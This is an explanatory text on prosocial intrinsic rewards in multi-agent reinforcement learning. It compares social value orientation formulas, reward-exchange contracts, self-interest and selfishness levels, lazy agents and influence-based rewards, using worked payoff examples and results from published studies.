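In 2020, McKee and colleagues brought SVO into multi-agent reinforcement learning through interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. In this theory, the rules of a game determine a "given" matrix of payoffs. Each player transforms it into an "effective" matrix according to their own preferences, then acts on the effective matrix.

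The table shows the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma under two such transformations. An altruistic player counts only the other player's payoff, and a competitive player counts their own payoff minus the other's.

| Own choice, other's choice | Given | Altruistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

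The altruistic player does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, and the competitive player does better by defecting. McKee and colleagues compare this to learning agents, where the given payoffs correspond to the extrinsic reward and the effective payoffs to the training reward.

### The weighted sum

The simplest way to turn an angle θ into a training reward is to use it to set two weights:

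Uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own extrinsic reward and r̄ is the average of the others' rewards. At 0° the weights on rᵢ and r̄ are 1 and 0, so the agent learns only from its own reward and is indifferent to what the others get. At 45° both weights are 0.71, and in a two-player game the agent maximizes the sum of the two players' rewards. At 90° only the others' rewards count.

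McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) use this formula in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* and credit Griesinger and Livingston with its underlying model. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same weights to costs in two-player games. It generally limits the angle to between −90° and 90°, because a player outside that range would try to raise its own costs. Wei and colleagues also use the name SVO for a weighted sum, with weights α and 1 − α. Their preferred α of 0.3 gives the same ratio of weights as an angle of about 67°, although they also include a separate preference for equality.

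McKee, Bai and Fiske trained agents at 0° and 45° in Coins, where a player gains 1 for each coin it takes and loses 2 each time the other player takes one of its coins. The 0° agents took every coin they could, and their collective return stayed around zero. The 45° agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone. People who then played with the agents rated the 45° agents as much warmer, though slightly less competent.

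### The target angle

McKee and colleagues' original 2020 formula works differently. It first computes the angle of the rewards that the agents actually received,

θ(R) = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

and then subtracts a penalty for the gap between this observed angle and the agent's target:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ(R)|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty. The observed angle is 0° if only the agent receives reward, 45° if its reward equals the others' average, and 90° if only the others receive reward. The angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's reward and the others' average, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same angle as 200 and 100.

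McKee and colleagues give the targets in degrees and don't state a unit for the gap. Radians seem more likely. In one game they used a weight of 0.2, so a gap of 45° would reduce the reward at every step by 0.157 if measured in radians (0.2 × 0.785), but by 9, the equivalent of nine apples, if measured in degrees. They also give the spread of their targets in both units.

The table compares the two formulas for a single step, using w = 0.2 and radians:

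| | Own 1, others 0 | Own 1, others 1 | Own 0, others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target angle, 0° | 1 | 0.843 | −0.314 |
| Weighted sum, 45° | 0.707 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Target angle, 45° | 0.843 | 1 | −0.157 |
| Weighted sum, 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target angle, 90° | 0.686 | 0.843 | 0 |

With a target of 0°, an agent that eats an apple gets 1 if the others get nothing and 0.843 if they get an apple each. McKee and colleagues call this agent "individualistic", but it is not indifferent to others, because its training reward falls when they earn apples. It does best when the others earn exactly zero, whereas a competitive agent in the psychologists' sense gains more the further the others fall behind. If fines push the others' average reward below zero while the agent's own reward is positive, the observed angle becomes negative and the agent is penalized again.

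At 45°, the weighted sum rewards a large total, while the target angle rewards equal shares. The two differ more at 90°, where the weighted-sum altruist gets nothing for its own apples but the target-angle "altruist" still gets their full value, minus the penalty. On a single step, the target-angle agent is better off eating an apple while the others get none (0.686) than getting none while they eat (0).

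The single-step figures understate the penalty because McKee and colleagues computed the angle from smoothed rewards, which Hughes and colleagues also used for inequity aversion, so one apple can affect the angle for many steps. If an altruist eats an apple while the others earn nothing, and the angle stays at 0° for four steps, the penalties add up to 1.26, more than the reward for the apple.

### Is the difference at zero degrees large enough to matter?

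McKee and colleagues report that groups with a target of 0° learned in much the same way as own-reward learners in earlier studies. This is not surprising in the commons and public goods games they used, because own-reward learners already do so badly in these games that the 0° groups could hardly do worse.

A later benchmark allows a comparison in other games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, re-implemented the target-angle formula in nine games and also trained own-reward learners in each. These are the collective returns in four of them:

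| Game | Own-reward learners | Target angle of 0° |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 12 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 |

In Mushrooms, five players can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 in total and shared equally among all five. An agent trained only on its own reward gets 0.4 from a green mushroom. An agent with a target angle of 0° gets the same 0.4, but a penalty is subtracted because the observed angle is 45° when all players receive equal rewards. Guo and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.5 for their Clean Up game. At that weight, the penalty would be 0.39, almost cancelling the gain.

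These results suggest that the penalty matters where agents can profit from actions that also benefit others. But in Harvest the agents with a 0° target did slightly better, and this is not a controlled test because the two sets of runs may have differed in other settings. Guo and colleagues describe both methods as encouraging "selfish behavior" and don't discuss the difference.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma under both formulas

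In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Cooperating therefore gives the higher weighted sum when 3 sin θ is greater than cos θ, which is true above about 18.4°. This threshold falls inside the psychologists' individualistic range, so a person classed as an individualist at 20° would cooperate in this game, whether the other player cooperated or defected.

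With a target of 45°, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 with no penalty, because the payoffs are equal. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the other gets 0, so the observed angle is 0° and the defector's training reward is 4 − 0.785w. Mutual cooperation is stable only if w is at least about 1.27. Mutual defection is stable at any weight, because each player gets 1 with no penalty, while a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 and a penalty.

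The next table shows how much a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting. It uses a weight of 2 for the target angle, which is large enough to change some of the choices.

| | Gain if the other cooperates | Gain if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0° | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum, 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Weighted sum, 90° | 3 | 3 |
| Target angle, 0° | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Target angle, 45° | 0.57 | −2.57 |
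| Target angle, 90° | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A target of 0° makes defecting more attractive than it is for an own-reward learner. A target of 45° turns the game into a Stag Hunt, as the two inequity penalties did. A target of 90° makes cooperation the best choice whether the other player cooperates or defects, if the weight is high enough.

For targets between 45° and 90°, mutual defection can stop being stable only if the target is above 67.5°, the midpoint between the 45° that two defectors observe and the 90° that a lone cooperator observes. If the target is below 67.5°, a lone cooperator's angle is further from it than a defector's.

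McKee, Bai and Fiske present the weighted sum as a new implementation of the same idea. But in this game, switching formulas changes which outcomes are stable, so results with one formula don't automatically carry over to the other.

### Thirty agents in groups of five

McKee and colleagues tested the target-angle formula in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five to play each 1,000-step episode, so each agent's partners varied between episodes.

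In each game, 12 populations were uniform, with all agents in a population sharing a target of 0°, 45° or 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with average targets from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. McKee and colleagues set the weights at 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup because these values gave the highest collective return in trial populations of altruists. Other targets might have done better with other weights.

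The table gives the average collective return and an equality score. The score is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
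| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

As the formula would suggest, the uniform 45° populations in HarvestPatch had the highest equality of all but earned only about 13% more than the 0° populations. A 45° target rewards equal shares, which agents can have even if they strip the patches together and each earn very little.

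Guo and colleagues found a similar jump at high angles. In their Clean Up game, groups with a uniform target earned 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. In Harvest: Open, the figures were 68, 238 and 255. These results loosely fit the Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, though the games are too complicated for its 67.5° threshold to apply exactly.

McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game to see how the angle changed behaviour. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, kept further away from other agents, and cleaned more. They also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view. Even so, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

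### Altruists who took the apples

The uniform altruists produced a lot of reward, but a few agents collected most of it. McKee and colleagues explain that most agents supported the group, which brought them close to their 90° target, while a few specialized in eating. They write that the eaters took on the "burden" of being selfish "in contravention of their intrinsic preferences".

The eaters missed their target, but they were not necessarily acting against their training reward. If the gap is in radians, the largest penalty for a 90° agent with non-negative rewards is 0.157 per step in Cleanup, or 157 over an episode. Suppose two of the five agents ate everything in an average altruist group. Each would eat about 282 apples and lose at most 157 to the penalty, for a training reward of at least 125. An agent that ate no apples and hit its target exactly would get 0.

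This also supports reading the gap in radians. If it were in degrees, an eater could lose up to 9,000 in reward over an episode while collecting only a few hundred apples, and it would be hard to explain why any agent settled into that role.

The formula can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues saw something similar with reward weights. In two-player Cleanup, lowering the weight on an agent's own reward from 0.9 to 0.1 increased the amount of cleaning and divided it more evenly. But when the weight became extremely small, both the rewards and the work became very unequal. Even if each agent cares almost only about the other's apples, the group still needs somebody to eat them. Kelley and Thibaut had described this problem in people. In some games, when one person acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by accepting the benefit than by doing the same in return.

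### Do mixed populations do better?

In Cleanup, the mixed populations with an average angle of 75° did best. They earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity. A group with some agents more inclined to eat and others more inclined to clean would plausibly divide the work better.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because there were no uniform populations at 75° and so the average angle changed along with the mix. The two groups share only one average, 45°, where mixing made little difference (764 against 666 in HarvestPatch, with large variation between runs, and 6 against 1 in Cleanup). Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

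*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the agents' behaviour varied. The score is roughly the probability that two agents from the same population choose different actions in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, populations of four with targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° scored 0.37, while populations of four with identical targets of 45° scored 0.30, the same as populations without SVO. Mixed targets therefore produced more varied behaviour. Adding agents also did so in separate runs without SVO, where going from four agents to eight raised the score from 0.36 to 0.49, but the agents did not earn more.

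Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, switched to the weighted sum and used a wider range of games. Three of the games are versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players walk around collecting green tokens for cooperation and red tokens for defection. When the players meet, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs. A player with three green tokens and one red, for example, counts as cooperating with probability 75%. The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, resembles the Mushrooms game above.

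One study trained agents with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° together, adding one at 90° in the mushroom game. It also trained a separate "selfish baseline" of agents that learned only from their own reward. These baseline agents all collected similar mixtures of tokens, while the mixtures differed clearly among agents with different angles, with higher angles leading to a larger share of green tokens.

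Madhushani and colleagues then tested whether training against such varied agents helps new learners deal with unfamiliar partners. They trained the learners on their own reward only, against either the mixed-angle agents or the baseline. A method scores 1 if it got the best result of all the methods tested in every scenario, and 0 if it got the worst in every scenario.

| Game | Practised with mixed angles | Practised with own-reward learners |
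|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

The benefit was small and mostly limited to the Stag Hunt, where the learners that practised with mixed angles learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the others always defected. In Chicken, the mixed-angle learners also adapted to their partners but still scored lower overall.

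In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every new learner defected against everyone. Madhushani and colleagues explain that their mixed-angle agents either always cooperated or always defected, and the best reply to both is to defect. The agents' fixed behaviour follows from the weighted sum. With their payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator), the best choice in a single meeting is to cooperate above about 34° and to defect below about 14°, whatever the partner does. Only an agent between those angles would have a reason to choose differently against different partners, and none of the four angles was in that range. The new learners therefore never practised with a partner that defected in response to defection, but several of the test partners did.

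### Angles given in words

Recent work also gives language models an SVO, usually by describing it in the prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* explains the measure to simulated players of a resource game and assigns each player an angle. In trades, players with self-regarding angles asked for more than they offered far more often than prosocial players did. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives models an orientation in a game where two players alternate choosing to take or pass, and measures how often the models take at each turn. It also tests whether the models understand the rules, and repeats the game with the action and player labels swapped.

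When the angle is in the prompt, it is an instruction to the model rather than part of a training reward. A language model told to play at 0° follows a description of an individualist, and its behaviour depends on how it interprets that description. An angle of zero can therefore mean that other agents' rewards carry no weight, that their success lowers the agent's reward, or that a model is told to act like someone who puts themselves first.

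## How much reward must agents share before cooperation pays, and what does that figure measure?

The simplest prosocial design adds a share of the other agents' reward to an agent's own, without a target angle or a penalty for being ahead or behind. Because the share is a single number, researchers can ask how large it must be before cooperating becomes the better choice. Game theorists have proposed two measures of this, the self-interest level and the selfishness level. Both describe the payoffs of a game, although their names suggest a trait of the players.

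### One prosocial player in a Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer train an agent on the reward

Uᵢ = (1 − a)Rᵢ + aRⱼ

where Rᵢ is the agent's own extrinsic reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and a is the weight on the partner. They call an agent "fully prosocial" at a = 0.5, where both rewards count equally, and "selfless" at a = 1.

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this reward in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With the payoffs used earlier, a cooperator gets 4 if the other player cooperates and 0 if not, and a defector gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if not. If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so an own-reward learner cooperates only if p is above 1/2. They assume that each player makes the best choice given its expectation, then adjusts the expectation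 after seeing what the other did. Two own-reward learners that both start with p below 1/2 will defect, see each other defect, and keep defecting.

If one player has a weight of 0.5, it values mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 1, and either mismatch at 1.5. Cooperating is better for it whatever the other does (4 against 1.5, or 1.5 against 1), so it cooperates from the start. Its partner comes to expect this and begins to cooperate too, because cooperating then earns it 4 and defecting earns 3. The prosocial player ends up with an extrinsic reward of 4 instead of 1, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's own reward benefits from the change.

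In this game, any weight above 1/3 is enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that every two-player Stag Hunt has some weight at which a single prosocial player leaves mutual cooperation as the only outcome that learning settles on. Smaller weights help by reducing how confident a player must be that its partner will hunt. If hunting together gives each player 2, foraging always gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2, a learner that values only its own reward hunts only when p, the probability that its partner hunts, is above 3/4. A learner with a weight of 0.5 hunts when p is above 3/8.

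In experiments with pairs of learners in the matrix game, making one agent prosocial worked nearly as well as making both prosocial. With five players, the result depended on who played with whom. When four players each played only with a central fifth player, making the central player prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would cooperate. When everyone played with everyone else, one prosocial player had little influence. In a game where everyone's benefit depends on the player who makes the least effort, groups coordinated poorly even when all five players were prosocial.

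The agents also have to cooperate by chance before they can learn to do it. In one grid game, a stag chases the nearest agent, and an agent that touches it alone loses points. Early in training, the agent being chased usually touched the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag.

### Why this fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 18.4° threshold for the weighted sum corresponds to a weight of 1/4 on the partner's reward, and a player with a higher weight always cooperates. But a partner that values only its own reward gets 4 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. The prosocial player then gets 0, whereas it would get 1 if neither player were prosocial.

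A partner's best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and suggest strategies there that cooperate only if the partner does. They also advise against using prosocial agents with partners that don't adapt.

### Exchanging reward

If one prosocial player isn't enough, all the players can share. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose a contract called reward exchange. Each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that player i ends up with

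rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other players. With s = 3/4, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting adds 1 to a player's own reward, of which it keeps a share s. Cooperating adds 3 to the other player's reward, of which 3(1 − s) comes back. The two are equal at s = 3/4, and if the players keep any less, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The self-interest level is this limit, the largest share players can keep at which cooperating is still as good as defecting. It is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

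A high self-interest level means agents need to share only a little of their reward to make cooperation worthwhile. The lowest possible level is 1/n for n players, where every player receives the group's average reward and so does best by maximising the total.

### Adding a multiple of total welfare

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) leave each player's payoff intact and add a multiple m of the total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest m that makes a social optimum (an outcome with the highest possible total) a Nash equilibrium.

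In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, for a total of 6. If each player adds m times the total to its own reward, it values mutual cooperation at 3 + 6m. Defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4 but reduces the total to 4, so the defector values it at 4 + 4m. Cooperating is at least as good once m reaches 1/2. Apt and Schäfer show that the threshold is always the player's gain from the most tempting deviation divided by the group's loss from it. Here the gain is 1 and the loss is 2.

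The figures of 3/4 and 1/2 state the same trade-off. A player's own payoff counts twice in the modified game, once by itself and once as part of the total. At m = 1/2, the player gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and the other player's a weight of 0.5. Dividing both by 2 doesn't change which choice is better, and it gives 3/4 and 1/4, the shares in the contract. In both cases a player counts its own reward three times as heavily as the other's. For n players who all use the same m, the conversion is

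s = (1 + m)/(1 + nm)

The two measures can still lead to different conclusions about a game because their standards for success differ. Apt and Schäfer require only that mutual cooperation be an equilibrium. The Stag Hunt already has that equilibrium, so its selfishness level is 0, although players may well end up at mutual defection. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do, which takes some reward sharing even in the Stag Hunt. If the reward for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 1 to 1.5, the selfishness level would stay at 1/2, but the self-interest level would fall from 3/4 to 5/8, because a player facing a defector would give up more by cooperating.

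Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, derive a formula for two-player dilemmas. If the lone cooperator gets 0, the selfishness level is (T − R)/(2R − T) when T is greater than R, and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only the "greed" payoffs, T and R. They prove that adding the required welfare always resolves Chicken but can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as it would with the payoff of 1.5.

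### Adding players

The figures also react differently to the size of the group. In one way of extending the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays 1 and the others split a benefit of 3. In another, each of the others gets the full 3. The conversion formula gives these values:

| Players | Split 3: self-interest level | Split 3: selfishness level | 3 each: self-interest level | 3 each: selfishness level |
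|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/17 |

When the other players split the benefit of cooperation, adding players leaves the selfishness level unchanged but increases the share of reward each player must give away. When each of the others gets the full benefit, adding players lowers the selfishness level and leaves the required share unchanged. Apt and Schäfer use the selfishness level and the second kind of game, and correctly conclude that the dilemma there becomes less acute as players join. Willis and colleagues use the required share and the first kind of game, and are also right that cooperation among many players may require them to share almost everything.

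A self-interest level can therefore be low just because the group is large. In the split-benefit game, each player can count its own reward three times as heavily as any one other player's, whatever the group size, but the share it keeps falls as the number of other players grows. Guo and colleagues set reward exchange in their benchmark by this ratio of weights, which makes games of different sizes easier to compare.

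Equal sharing can also make agents give away more reward than necessary. If three players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, equal sharing requires each player to give away 2/5 of its reward. A quarter is enough if it all goes to the player whose cooperation the giver depends on. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the largest share of reward that players can keep under such targeted transfers while still having reason to cooperate. In the circle, it is 3/4 regardless of the number of players.

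### Estimates for Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Games with thousands of steps have no payoff table to work from, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the level by training agents. Their paper, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, uses three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and the third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players.

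Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent on its own reward, then added players one at a time so that the agents could learn how the game worked before facing a full group. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four used the apples sustainably, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. The researchers then reduced s in stages, from 1 to an equal split, and continued training at each stage. They deliberately started with agents that had learned to defect. If even these agents switched to cooperation at some value of s, defection was probably no longer stable under the payoffs at that value.

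The estimate is the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best return at any s. These are the average returns near the threshold, over five runs:

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Both ranges are much lower than the 3/4 of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly because these games have seven players. At a share of 0.29, an agent weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's, compared with three times in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

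The difference between the two games is less certain. Willis and colleagues used a lenient cut-off of 0.1 for statistical significance, and the result for Clean Up at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

In recordings of Clean Up from before the reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After the exchange, one of them cleaned full time. It ate no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

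The researchers also trained new groups directly from single-agent policies, without the gradual steps. Groups that kept all their own reward failed to cooperate, while groups at the estimated level succeeded. Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated range allows also succeeded, but learned more slowly. Agents evidently must share more of their reward to escape an established pattern of defection than to learn to cooperate from a fresh start.

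The estimate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. It uses the best return these learners achieved as its measure of full cooperation, but in Commons Harvest a single agent with the whole map to itself earned more. A better algorithm might give a different threshold.

### Mushrooms that paid the chooser

Externality Mushrooms has the same red and green mushrooms as the Mushrooms game described earlier. A red one gives the eater 1, and a green one gives 2 in total, of which the eater gets 0.4. Externality Mushrooms also has blue ones, which give 3 in total to everyone except the eater. Collective return fell slightly as the agents shared more of their rewards, even though the game looks like a dilemma.

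Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms gives up some reward now, but it gets a share each time another agent eats one of the new ones. Willis and colleagues conclude that eating green mushrooms is the better strategy even for a purely self-interested agent. When they tested mixtures of trained policies, agents generally earned more with the cooperative policy, and the group earned the most in total with a single defector. The game therefore does not meet their definition of a social dilemma, which requires every additional cooperator to raise the group's total reward.

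Own-reward learners that started with all five players never discovered this. They ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned less than they could have, because the reward from green ones arrived many steps later and the algorithm didn't link it to the original choice. The problem went away when players were added gradually. A green mushroom gives the eater a reward of 2 when it plays alone and 1 when there are two players, so agents in small groups had an immediate reason to eat green mushrooms, and they kept doing so as the group grew.

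The agents that ate red mushrooms in the five-player game put their own immediate reward first, but their policy was bad for them as well as for the group. An observer who saw only that game would probably call them selfish.

### Whose selfishness?

Apt and Schäfer describe the selfishness level as "a measure of the players' willingness to cooperate". Roesch and colleagues describe it both as a measure of how far a game's payoffs encourage self-directed behaviour and as "how much an egotistical player values their own payoff" over collective welfare.

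Apt and Schäfer's first description is the accurate one. An egotistical player gives the others' welfare no weight in any game, while the selfishness level varies from game to game. Take a public goods game in which four players contribute money, and an organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally. Their formula gives a selfishness level of 0.5 if the organiser doubles the pot and 0.125 if the organiser triples it, even if the same four players play both games with the same attitudes. The figure measures how much weight on total welfare would be enough to make full contribution an equilibrium, not how much weight the players actually give it.

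The self-interest level likewise describes how much reward a contract would have to make agents share. Willis and colleagues suggest using it to find systems where cooperation is likely to fail, so that designers know where to intervene, and this use doesn't require any claim about the agents' motives.

### Lazy agents

Giving every agent the group's total reward removes the conflict of interest but makes learning harder. An agent gets rewarded when its teammates succeed even if it does nothing, and its own useful actions may barely change a total that depends on everyone. Researchers use the term "lazy agent" for one that ends up contributing almost nothing.

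The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one way the lazy-agent problem arises, and credits the problem to Sunehag and colleagues. After one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration can interfere with it and lower their shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive. In a warehouse task in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), one agent trained on team reward carried almost no boxes during a successful episode. Adding an estimate of causal effects to the training removed the lazy agents and raised the team's reward.

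Free-riding under shared reward has reappeared in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among their recurring failures. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) attributes lazy agents to the structure of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Its remedy includes a measure of how much each agent influenced the result.

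Partial sharing may avoid some of this. Suppose the rewards of seven agents vary independently and by equal amounts. An agent's own results then account for a seventh of the variation in its training reward under a common reward, but about half when it keeps a 0.29 share of its own reward. This fits the tests on new groups, where the estimated self-interest level produced better results than a common reward in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Willis and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility.

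"Lazy" describes conduct, and it can mislead in the same way as "selfish". A lazy agent may contribute nothing even though its training reward counts everyone equally. Inactivity also isn't always a failure, since in Commons Harvest with a common reward, all seven agents would have earned more if six had stayed in an empty corner while one harvested.

### A contract or a concern for others?

Exchanging rewards and using a weighted sum of rewards can lead to identical training. If two agents each learn from three quarters of their own reward and a quarter of the other's, the algorithm makes the same updates whether the designer calls this a contract or a social preference. Under a contract, though, each agent gives the other a quarter of the reward it earned. With a social preference, no reward is transferred, because the other agent's reward is only a term in the training objective.

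The difference between giving weight to a partner's reward and transferring reward to the partner is clearest when only one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does it. If the first player gives its partner's reward a weight of 0.4 in training, it switches to cooperating but the partner still defects, and they earn 0 and 4. If the first player instead commits to handing over 40% of its reward, the partner switches to cooperating because it now gains from the first player's success, while the first player still does better by defecting. The first player earns 4 and hands over 1.6, so they end up with 2.4 and 1.6, and both do better than under mutual defection.

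Two players who care only about their own rewards would therefore agree to exchange a little over a quarter of them if they expected mutual defection otherwise, because cooperation would raise what each receives from 1 to 3. Willis and colleagues present this as an advantage over intrinsic rewards, which a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt. But the players need a currency that they value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. They must also expect to do worse without the contract. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign a contract that would give it 3.

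In the Melting Pot experiments, the researchers set the share, so the agents could not accept or refuse a contract. The results show how trained agents behave once a contract is in place, not whether own-reward learners would agree to one.

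## Which other intrinsic rewards have made learners cooperate?

The designs so far either add other agents' rewards to a learner's own or compare the two. Three other designs have also led agents to cooperate. In one, agents earn extra reward for changing what others do. In another, simulated evolution selects the intrinsic reward. In the third, each agent uses its own experience to estimate how well the others are doing.

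### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for affecting other agents' actions. An agent's training reward at each step is

αe + βc

where e is its extrinsic reward, c is its influence on the others, and α and β are weights.

To compute c, the algorithm starts with the probabilities another agent assigns to its next actions after seeing the first agent's action. It then replaces that action with others the first agent might have taken and averages the resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each action was. The average describes how the other agent would behave if it ignored the first. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they match and grows as they differ more. The algorithm sums the divergences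 over all the other agents.

Suppose one agent walks north half the time and otherwise stands still. A second agent goes north with probability 0.9 if the first walks and 0.1 if it stands still, which averages to 0.5. The first agent's influence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, whether it walks or stands still. The influence would be zero if the second agent ignored the first. It would also be zero if the first agent always walked, because the second agent's average probability of going north would then be 0.9, the same as its probability when the first walks.

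This calculation doesn't use the second agent's reward, so the influence is 0.37 whether that agent goes north to reach an apple or to escape a beam. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that the reward applies "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They also cite an earlier project that gave a video-game character a similar goal, influence over the player's next state, to make it a better enemy.

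### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward. In the basic version, the training program reads the other agents' policies directly, and only some agents earn the influence reward. In the communication version, agents send each other symbols and earn the reward when a symbol changes what a listener does. In the third version, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions by watching them, and uses its predictions to estimate its own influence without access to their rewards or policies. It earns the reward only for influencing agents it can see.

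These are the collective returns for groups of five:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own-reward learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the own-reward learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues excluded from the Harvest figures any run in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a group with one fewer harvester does very well without cooperating.

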